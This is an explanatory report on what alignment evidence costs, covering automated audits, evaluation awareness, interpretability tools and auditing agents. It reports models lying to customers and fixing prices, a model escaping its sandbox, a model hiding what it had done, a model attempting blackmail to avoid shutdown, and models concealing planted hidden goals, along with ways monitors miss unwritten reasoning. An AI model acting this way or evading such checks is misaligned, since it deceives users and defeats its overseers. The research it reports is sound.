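The main test was an automated audit. An auditor model played a user, invented tools and their results, and could rewind a conversation to try another approach. A scoring model then graded each transcript on more than 20 traits, such as deception and sycophancy. Researchers spent many person-days thinking of scenarios for the auditor to explore.

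| Activity | Scale | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | About 2,400 investigations, three for each of about 770 scenarios | Not disclosed |
| Comparison with other companies' models | 362 investigations per model | Not disclosed |
| Open-ended audits by AI agents | About 50 rounds of 20 agents | Not disclosed |
| Review of training transcripts | Several hundred thousand, summarised and rated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not disclosed |
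| Check for deliberate underperformance | 1,000 transcripts | Not disclosed |
| Outside test by the UK AI Security Institute | Number of runs not disclosed | 3 working days |
| Outside test by Apollo Research | Number of runs not disclosed | Access from 24 January, end date not disclosed |
| Outside test by Andon Labs | One simulated business | Not disclosed |

As a rough estimate, if the experts worked 500 hours, their time would cost about $60,000 at TasteVal's wage. If there were 100,000 test transcripts, they would cost $184,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price per run. The transcript figure could be several times too high or too low, and neither figure includes the software that Anthropic had built for earlier models. Even $1 million would be 1% to 2% of the $50 million to $100 million that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives for training a frontier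 model.

By the rule of three, if a behaviour never appeared in 2,400 independent investigations, its rate in those settings would be below about 1 in 800, with 95% confidence. If the three repeats of each scenario added no information, the bound would rise to about 1 in 260. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit will certainly miss some very rare failures, because the public will use the model far more than the auditor did.

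Andon Labs got its alignment evidence from a capability test, which measured how much money Opus 4.6 could make running a simulated vending-machine business. The model earned a record amount, but it fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. Its instructions were to do what it takes to maximise profits, so the result is weaker evidence about how it behaves under ordinary instructions.

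### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic first corrected the published card on 6 February, so Apollo had at most 13 days with the model before release.

Apollo used staff time and computing to run preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6. It found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected those experiments to take a long time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Its joint statement with Anthropic says that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

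At about the same stage, the UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. The institute reported finding no sabotage. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Despite that decline, Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests when the Institute asked directly. Shown two conversations and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. It recognised a single conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 was also less likely to mention its suspicion, it was harder for testers to know which runs to doubt.

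Apollo saw frequent remarks about testing and the Institute saw few, which may be because they used different tests. The Institute warned that evaluation awareness complicated its results too. It also said that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident it wouldn't be noticed.

Anthropic judged the problem less serious than Apollo did. It had improved its tests and could draw on interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in real use, so it did not think evaluation awareness was preventing it from learning about important alignment issues. Apollo's statement is about what it could learn from its own experiments, so both judgements could be right. If so, the model was harder to assess from outside Anthropic than from inside.

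*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic treated Apollo's result as a minor procedural matter when it should have caused alarm. Anthropic did give the episode its own subsection, but it left Apollo out of both its opening list of outside assessments, which names only the Institute and Andon Labs, and its key findings on alignment.

### How evaluation awareness raises the cost

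Evaluation awareness makes each clean run less informative. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 45.5% of tests. Only about 1,635 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 545, and the tester needs about 5,500 runs to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. The tester needs 60,000 runs if the model recognises 95% of tests, and no number of runs is enough if it recognises all of them.

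Extra runs also add little evidence if the model can tell that the scenarios with the best opportunities to misbehave are tests. Testers therefore have to build more convincing tests, which raises the fixed cost. Anthropic used a separate model to screen the auditor's actions for anything needlessly unrealistic. It also gave the auditor a small library of internal documents, code and transcripts of high-stakes work at the company. Anthropic expected this material to help the auditor create sabotage scenarios almost indistinguishable from real use. An outside tester could copy the method only if a developer shared similar confidential material.

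Testers can also start from real conversations. With users' permission, Anthropic took conversations in which older Claude models had behaved badly and had Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each continue them five times. Because the history is real, the model has less reason to suspect a test. But if the new model asked a question or used a tool earlier than the old one had, Anthropic often could not score the result. These conversations also show only problems that users have already encountered.

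A model may recognize even a realistic scenario as a test, and its output may not show this. To find out, testers have to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers gave the model pairs of sentences, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. They recorded the model's internal activity for each sentence and subtracted one recording from the other, which gave them a pattern associated with being tested.

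They then repeated the tests while suppressing that pattern. Any interference with a model's internal activity might change its behaviour, so each experiment needed several versions. Anthropic compared the unaltered model with versions that had one of four test-related patterns suppressed, and with controls that had unrelated patterns suppressed. With three controls, there would be eight versions, and running all 2,400 investigations on each would take 19,200 investigations. Anthropic also ran the comparison on separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge.

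Suppressing one of the four patterns made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but stayed below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The largest increases were in helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful instructions from developers. The other three patterns had much smaller effects.

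Anthropic could not choose between two interpretations of this result. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, because real use gives it no reason to suspect a test. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Deciding between the two would take still more experiments. A tester who can only exchange text with the model cannot run this kind of experiment.

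The problem continued after Opus 4.6. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* calls the card thorough but argues that Anthropic still underestimated evaluation awareness. One reason it gives is that monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down.

### Using one assessment for several models

Anthropic's next major assessment, in April, was of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a striking improvement on Opus 4.6 in many benchmarks. The model misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, quotes Anthropic's view that the model was its best aligned to date "by a significant margin", yet probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

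A model that is better aligned than its predecessor can still need a more expensive assessment if its failures would be worse, because worse failures call for a stricter bound on the failure rate.

The tests were similar in kind to those for Opus 4.6 and included pilot use, an automated audit, outside testing and, according to *Section 4b*, analyses of the model's internals. The alignment chapter grew from 68 pages to 91, although page counts are a crude guide to effort. Anthropic (2026) wrote a separate report on the model's alignment risks, dated 7 April. Three days later it clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

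For several later models, Anthropic relied partly on comparison with a more capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 similarly concludes that the model does not advance the frontier of capability.

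This approach saves work on claims about ability, but good conduct carries over less reliably from one model to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A clearer case is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A developer that relied on the predecessor's results would have missed these problems.

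### OpenAI's assessments during training

OpenAI assesses its models at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. OpenAI says a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and its "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

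Both companies gather evidence from their own employees' work with a model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a monitor check about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools. This evidence avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness because the work is real, but gathering it exposes the company to real failures.

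OpenAI did a lot of extra testing after its long-running model escaped its sandbox to post a result online. The company stopped its staff from using the model, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. OpenAI found that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is evidence that the tests measured the right thing. A developer can't get this evidence from test scores alone, and OpenAI got it only after building the tests, retraining the model and putting it back into use.

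OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run, and ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. The company's first guidelines, published on 28 September, cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

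Under this proposal, a developer would need to gather evidence repeatedly, including about models it may never release. For example, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Each of those runs would need its own documentation, even if only the last led to a released model.

Suppose a developer puts a base model through three reinforcement-learning runs and releases only the final result. If it assesses models only before release, it needs one assessment. If it has to update its evidence before each run and twice during it, it needs nine assessments in training, one before staff use and one before release. At the 500 expert hours each assumed for Opus 4.6, these 11 assessments would take 5,500 hours and cost about $655,000 in wages. If every assessment after the first took only a fifth as long, the total would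 fall to 1,500 hours.

These sums leave out delay. If each of the nine assessments during training held up work for three days, the developer would lose 27 working days, or more than five weeks. It could keep training while the assessors worked, but then the model might have changed by the time they finished.

The number of assessments could rise further if developers agreed on limits to capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later OpenAI proposal under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. OpenAI argues for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

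### Testing time and the gap between releases

Anthropic's releases in 2026 left little time between assessments. The table starts with Opus 4.6 and lists later models with known dates. The date for Opus 4.7 comes from All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, and the date for Fable 5 comes from The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Time since the model above |
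|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By 6 February | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Early June | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | About 2 months |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, Anthropic introduced at least six models in about 168 days, or one every four weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's three working days fit easily into four weeks, but one expert would need seven and a half weeks to show that a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI later gave a team from Apollo four months, which is more than four times the interval between Anthropic's models.

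An assessment can take longer than the interval between two releases, because a developer can test several models at once and start before training ends. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 throughout its later training. The shorter the interval, the more assessments have to run at once. If each took four months and a new model appeared every four weeks, the developer would need four or five teams working at the same time.

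A drawback of testing a model before training ends is that the model then changes. Apollo and the Institute both received early versions of Opus 4.6, and the Institute later took the extra step of confirming that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

Anthropic was also short of time, and its staff used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk, since it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But it warned that a misaligned model could tamper with its own tests in this way, and that hurried teams might accept code they did not fully understand. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model's capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic's ability to maintain its formal testing.

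Together with the modest cost estimated above, this supports the view that time and access limit alignment evidence more than money does. Paying Apollo more would not have delayed the model's release. Money can buy thousands of simultaneous automated investigations, but it can't greatly speed up experiments whose design depends on earlier results. Outsiders also can't buy the internal transcripts and model access that Anthropic used to study evaluation awareness unless a developer agrees to provide them.

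The distinction is less clear for the developer, which can get more time by postponing a release and giving up the revenue. In August, OpenAI similarly paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Mowshowitz suggested in September that Anthropic, whose Opus 5.5 was ahead of its rivals, could afford to hold back its next top models until the end of the year. The length of an assessment is therefore partly a commercial decision, and competition raises the cost of extra weeks.

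Resources still limited some of the tests. To check whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on 11,000 samples of that reasoning and another on paraphrases, which would have erased most hidden information. The two copies did about equally well on mathematics problems, so the wording probably hid little that mattered. Because of the resources required, Anthropic ran the experiment on an earlier version of the model and assumed the final version would give similar results.

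In another case, Anthropic lacked a working test of whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection in testing but still succeed after release. The test it used failed to bring out the model's full ability, and it had no other ready. Extra time would have helped only if its researchers had used it to develop a better test.

A short assessment can be enough when a model fails often. For example, OpenAI had enough evidence to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor.

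## Interpretability: the compute and expert time needed to look inside a model

Researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, to find suspicions or goals that it does not write down. These numbers are hard to interpret. A model appears to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated subjects.

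### What a sparse autoencoder does

A common remedy is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the activations as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe it with two equations, given here in simpler notation:

**f = σ(Ax + a)**

**x̂ = Bf + b**

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, f is the longer list, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from f. The function σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to make the following quantity as small as possible:

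**‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)**

The squared difference penalises a poor reconstruction, and λ sets the penalty for each entry of f in use. Each entry is a feature. If training goes well, a researcher looking at one word of a conversation finds perhaps 50 active features, many with a recognisable subject such as basketball or a bug in a program, instead of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

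A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has three separate costs. Researchers have to run the model on a large body of text and record its activations, train the SAE on those activations, and work out what its features mean. The SAE provides evidence about alignment only when someone uses it to study a model's behavior.

### The computing bill for Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released more than 2,000 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of small models that anyone can download. That count includes versions with different levels of sparsity. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

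Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. At one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion tokens produced about 100 tebibytes, or roughly 14 kilobytes for each token of about four characters. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them.

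Training a single SAE took little compute by the standards of AI research. One with 131,000 features could process the activations from 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours.

The whole suite took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) also puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models studied, excluding the compute used to produce that model's distillation labels. The 15% figure overstates the compute needed to study one model, because the suite also covers a 2-billion-parameter model and parts of a 27-billion-parameter one. With 2,000 SAEs in the suite, the average SAE took less than 0.01% of that training compute. The total is high because Google DeepMind chose to cover every layer and sublayer of two models,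 so that other researchers could study questions it had not anticipated.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a larger suite for Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the suite was built but doesn't report the total compute used. The storage and parameter figures come from Google DeepMind's announcement (2025).

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
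| Models covered | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B in full, 27B in part | Gemma 3: five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Activations or data stored | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Compute | About 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training | No total in the technical paper |

Some of the new tools read several layers at once, because a model can spread a concept across layers as well as neurons. Without special software, doubling the number of layers quadruples the compute these tools need. McDougall and colleagues describe software that skips inactive features, so that compute grows nearly in proportion to the number of layers. Even so, they trained tools that span every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

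### Whether the ratio would hold for a frontier model

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate one of the model's computing steps instead of rebuilding the activations. The paper's published compute estimates are for Gemma 2. A transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and one for the 9-billion-parameter model about 3,844 hours. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, these would cost about $420 and $7,700.

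Any ratio for a frontier model drawn from these works is therefore an extrapolation. Training a network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the cost of a set of SAEs as a share of the model's own training is approximately:

**share = (K × 2 × M × n × T) / (P × D)**

K is the number of SAEs, M the number of features in each, n the number of activations at one point in the model, and T the number of tokens used to train each SAE. P is the number of parameters in the model being studied, and D the number of tokens used to train it.

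Suppose a developer builds a model with ten times as many parameters and trains it on ten times as much text, with the model's depth and width each growing about 2.2-fold. The share needed to cover every layer with SAEs of the same size would then fall from 15% to roughly 0.7%. But a larger model probably represents more concepts, and Ameisen and colleagues say that even their transcoders are too small to learn a feature for every concept a model might know. If M × T had to grow about 22-fold to cover the additional concepts, the share would stay at 15%.

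The table shows what each tool would cost if its share carried over to a $100 million training run. The transcoder's share is based on the common estimate that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which puts Gemma 2 9B at about 4.2 × 10²³.

| Tool | Share of the model's training compute | Cost for a $100 million run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole Gemma Scope suite | 15% | $15 million |
| One cross-layer transcoder | 1.6% | $1.6 million |
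| Four SAEs of average cost | 0.03% | $30,000 |

A safety team with a specific question may not need the whole Gemma Scope 2 suite. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs from a subset of layers for finding the features behind a particular behaviour. Some methods are even cheaper, such as using pairs of sentences, as Anthropic did to find patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

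### Hours of work on a few dozen words

Ameisen and colleagues use a transcoder to trace how a model produced one token. They replace the parts of the model that the transcoder imitates, run a prompt, and draw a graph. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its lines show how strongly one feature drives another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Software then removes the less important parts, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and keeps roughly 80% of the influence on the answer.

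That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines for people to interpret. A researcher labels features by reading passages that activate them and groups those that do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough for all their cases. The researcher then tests the explanation by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the model changes as predicted. For example, when a model added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path estimating the size of the answer and another computing its last digit. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95.

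Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that looking inside a model takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. At TasteVal's wage of $119 an hour, three hours of this work would cost $357.

Expert time spent on interpretability can produce direct evidence about alignment. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which the model tended not to reveal when asked. Using interpretability methods, the company found features connected with the goal.

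In other cases, the hours yield little. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, the graph showed the model selecting the letter of the correct option but not how it determined which option was correct. That step happened in the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words and which the method takes as given. In another case, a user had disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and almost every node on the disguised words represented activity the transcoder had failed to explain. Attackers use such unusual text, so the method can fail on inputs that matter most to a safety team.

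### Automatic labels

Labeling every feature in a suite by hand is impractical. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, and labeling them at five minutes each would take 2.5 million hours and cost about $298 million.

McDougall and colleagues used a language model to check how interpretable their features were. They showed it passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, and asked it to explain the difference. They then gave a model this explanation with a shuffled set of passages and asked which ones would activate the feature. They scored the feature by how accurately the model answered.

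They give no cost for this procedure, but it can be roughly estimated. If each feature took 5,000 tokens to label and check, 30 million features would take 150 billion tokens. That would cost $15,000 at $0.10 per million tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash's price for input text, or $1.5 million at $10 per million. Even the higher figure is about 0.5% of the cost of human labelling.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from cheap automatic labels for a model's features but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels could also be wrong, even for simple addition, where the researchers could check a feature against every possible problem. Judging only from example passages, they had labeled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responded only to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expected worse confusion between features for subtly different kinds of refusal.

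A high automatic score is also weak evidence that a feature matters to the model, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features score as well as a trained network's, a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### Cheaper ways to look

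Circuit tracing has become easier to use since March 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that draws the graphs for popular open models. Two months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns, which the original graphs had lacked.

A newer method avoids both the second network and the labelling. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations would alter what the model is likely to write now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix J per layer, which turns a list of activations h into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

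**scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))**

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A researcher who applies the lens to one position in a transcript gets a ranked list of words and needs no separate labels. It is less certain that the lens saves compute. A set of 1,000 prompts contains far less text than the billions of tokens needed to train a sparse autoencoder, but calculating a full matrix can take thousands of passes through the model for each prompt.

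In one experiment, researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did not blackmail the executive in any of 180 runs. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers then suppressed the directions for a list of words about tests and fiction and ran the scenario another 180 times. The share of runs in which the model's output identified the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or about 7%.

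By the rule of three, the 180 clean runs would have supported a claim that the model attempts blackmail in fewer than 1.7% of runs in that setting. With suppression, the rate was 7%, about four times that bound. Interfering with a model's activations can have side effects, so the rate in real use may differ. Still, the experiment took only another 180 runs and the analysis, and it showed that the clean result depended partly on the model recognising a test. Additional runs without suppression could not have shown this.

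The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for at most a tenth of their variation. The researchers do not claim that all scheming would involve this part, since a model might misbehave in a well-practised way without using it.

### Looking inside one long agent run

Nobody traces a whole agent run by hand because it would take too long. Suppose tracing 50 words takes three hours and the run contains 2 million tokens, as in the first section's example. That is about 1.5 million words, or 30,000 50-word passages, so tracing them all would take roughly 90,000 hours, or 45 working years. Reading the transcript would take about 100 hours. The tracing estimate is probably too low, because each graph explains only one token and words far apart in a run can affect each other.

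A safety team could instead trace 20 decisions, such as when the agent deletes a file or reports its results. This takes 60 hours if the team can reduce the context of each decision to a few dozen words, and five hours if software also labels and groups the features well enough to cut the human work to 15 minutes per decision. Or a program could run the J-lens over the whole transcript and flag 100 positions where words such as "secret" or "fake" score highly, and a person could check each in two minutes. The table gives the labour cost of each approach for one run and for the 3,000 runs needed to bound a failure rate at 1 in 1,000.

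| Approach | Hours per run | Cost of one run | Cost of 3,000 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trace everything by hand | 90,000 | $10.7 million | $32 billion |
| Trace 20 decisions by hand | 60 | $7,140 | $21 million |
| Trace 20 decisions with automatic labels and groups | 5 | $595 | $1.8 million |
| Check 100 positions flagged with the J-lens | 3.3 | $397 | $1.2 million |

The savings depend on looking in the right places. If the run contains 1,000 decisions and the agent hides its intentions in only one, 20 decisions chosen at random have a 2% chance of including it. Choosing decisions based on the agent's visible actions helps only when the misconduct leaves some trace in those actions. The J-lens covers the whole run, but someone has to decide which words to search for.

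### One tool for many audits, or a new tool for every model

Ameisen and colleagues justify the cost of a transcoder by noting that researchers can spread it over all the circuits they later study. If a transcoder costs $1.6 million and each audit takes $7,140 in labour, ten audits cost about $167,000 each. With 1,000 audits, the average falls to $8,740, most of it labour.

Sharing the tools spreads the compute and expert time across more groups. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode worked together to reproduce and extend circuit tracing, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts the results. *Gemma Scope 2* similarly lets people build on a suite they could never have paid for themselves, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces it as background to its own research.

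A transcoder or similar tool fits only the model whose activations it was trained on, or close relatives of that model. Google's *Gemma Scope* web page offers one suite of tools for Gemma 2 and another, released more than 16 months later, for Gemma 3. Anthropic introduced a new model about every four weeks in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a $1.6 million transcoder for each model would cost about $21 million a year.

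Developers can avoid some of the rebuilding. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by further training the SAEs for the base models, because most features carry over. They also started from single-layer SAEs when building tools that read several layers. A developer that releases several models from one base could therefore reuse much of this work, though a new base model would need a new set of SAEs. The J-lens is probably easier to rebuild, and its developers used it on four Claude models in one paper.

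Every rebuilt tool also needs checking. Rechecking 1,000 labels at five minutes each would take 83 hours and cost about $9,900. Establishing that the whole tool can be trusted is harder, because researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, according to both Lieberum et al. and McDougall et al.

A developer who wants to argue that a model has no hidden goals also needs to know how often the tool would miss one. The most direct test is to train models with known hidden goals and see whether the tool finds them. The J-lens revealed signs of misbehaviour in both of the deliberately misaligned models its developers tried. Two successes show only, at 95% confidence, that the tool misses no more than 78% of such cases. Showing that it misses fewer than one in ten would take about 30 successes without a failure, each on a model with a different hidden goal.

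## Automated auditors and researchers: whether AI makes the evidence cheaper

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model to test human auditors. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test, which they called an auditing game. One team trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and not to admit that this was its objective. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

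With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Narrowing that range with human auditors is slow. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for a meaningful sample is nearly impossible. An AI agent can replay the same game from scratch as many times as the tester can afford, and the argument that alignment evidence is becoming cheaper is based on this.

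### Agents that play the auditing game

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the game to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early guess, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

If attempts were independent, at least one of just four would succeed 43% of the time. Pooling many agents did no better, so either the agents often missed the same things or the pooling discarded some correct answers. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so both success rates may be too high.

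Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens in each attempt and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

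The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 attempts in all. At $10 per million tokens, the price in the first section's example, the agent's own text would cost 25 cents per attempt and about $2,900 in total. Tool outputs and running the models under test would add to this, but no group of human auditors could make that many attempts for a similar amount.

The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write varied passages for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders, the costly tools described in the last section, helped little overall. On one model they raised the agent's score from 1 success in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the cheaper text-based tools reached 15 in 16.

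The agent's success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest group. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

That uncertainty limits how much a developer can learn from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. An audit that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 4.5% if the auditor detects 58% of such behaviours, but only to about 8% if it detects 22%. Both figures assume that people correctly check all ten of the auditor's guesses, because in a real audit nobody knows the right answer in advance.

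### How Petri and Bloom generate tests

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a public version of the kind of automated audit the company ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain English, for example to test whether an AI system in a hospital would disable a monitor before recommending an expensive treatment. An auditor model then acts out the scenario with the target, and a judge model grades the transcript, as in the Opus 4.6 audit. Petri's judge grades on 36 dimensions and has to pick out relevant quotations before writing its summary, so it invents fewer details.

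Anthropic tested Petri on 14 target models with 111 instructions. Five models served as auditors, producing 555 transcripts per target and 7,770 in total. Anthropic doesn't report the cost. If each transcript used 100,000 tokens across the auditor, the target and one judge, at $10 per million tokens, the audit would cost $555 per target.

The labour saving may be larger. An Anthropic researcher spent more than an afternoon building one test by hand, and recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes. At TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour, the labour cost falls from roughly $480 to $30. This comparison favours Petri, though, because the researcher had already worked out what to test and how before using Petri.

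*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The tool analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour, devises scenarios and runs them. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour. In a few days, Gupta and colleagues created tests for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, and ran them on 16 models. They did 300 runs for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, these would have cost about $35,000.

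A test of Bloom compared ordinary models instructed to adopt an unusual habit with uninstructed copies, for ten different habits. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

Both tools are better at comparing models than at measuring how often one will misbehave in real use. A model that was meant to become steadily more excitable differed from its ordinary copy by only about one point out of ten when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, but by about six points when other models ran them. Anthropic likewise warns that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms. A developer can use the tools to see whether a new version is worse than the last one, but a claim that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 needs other evidence.

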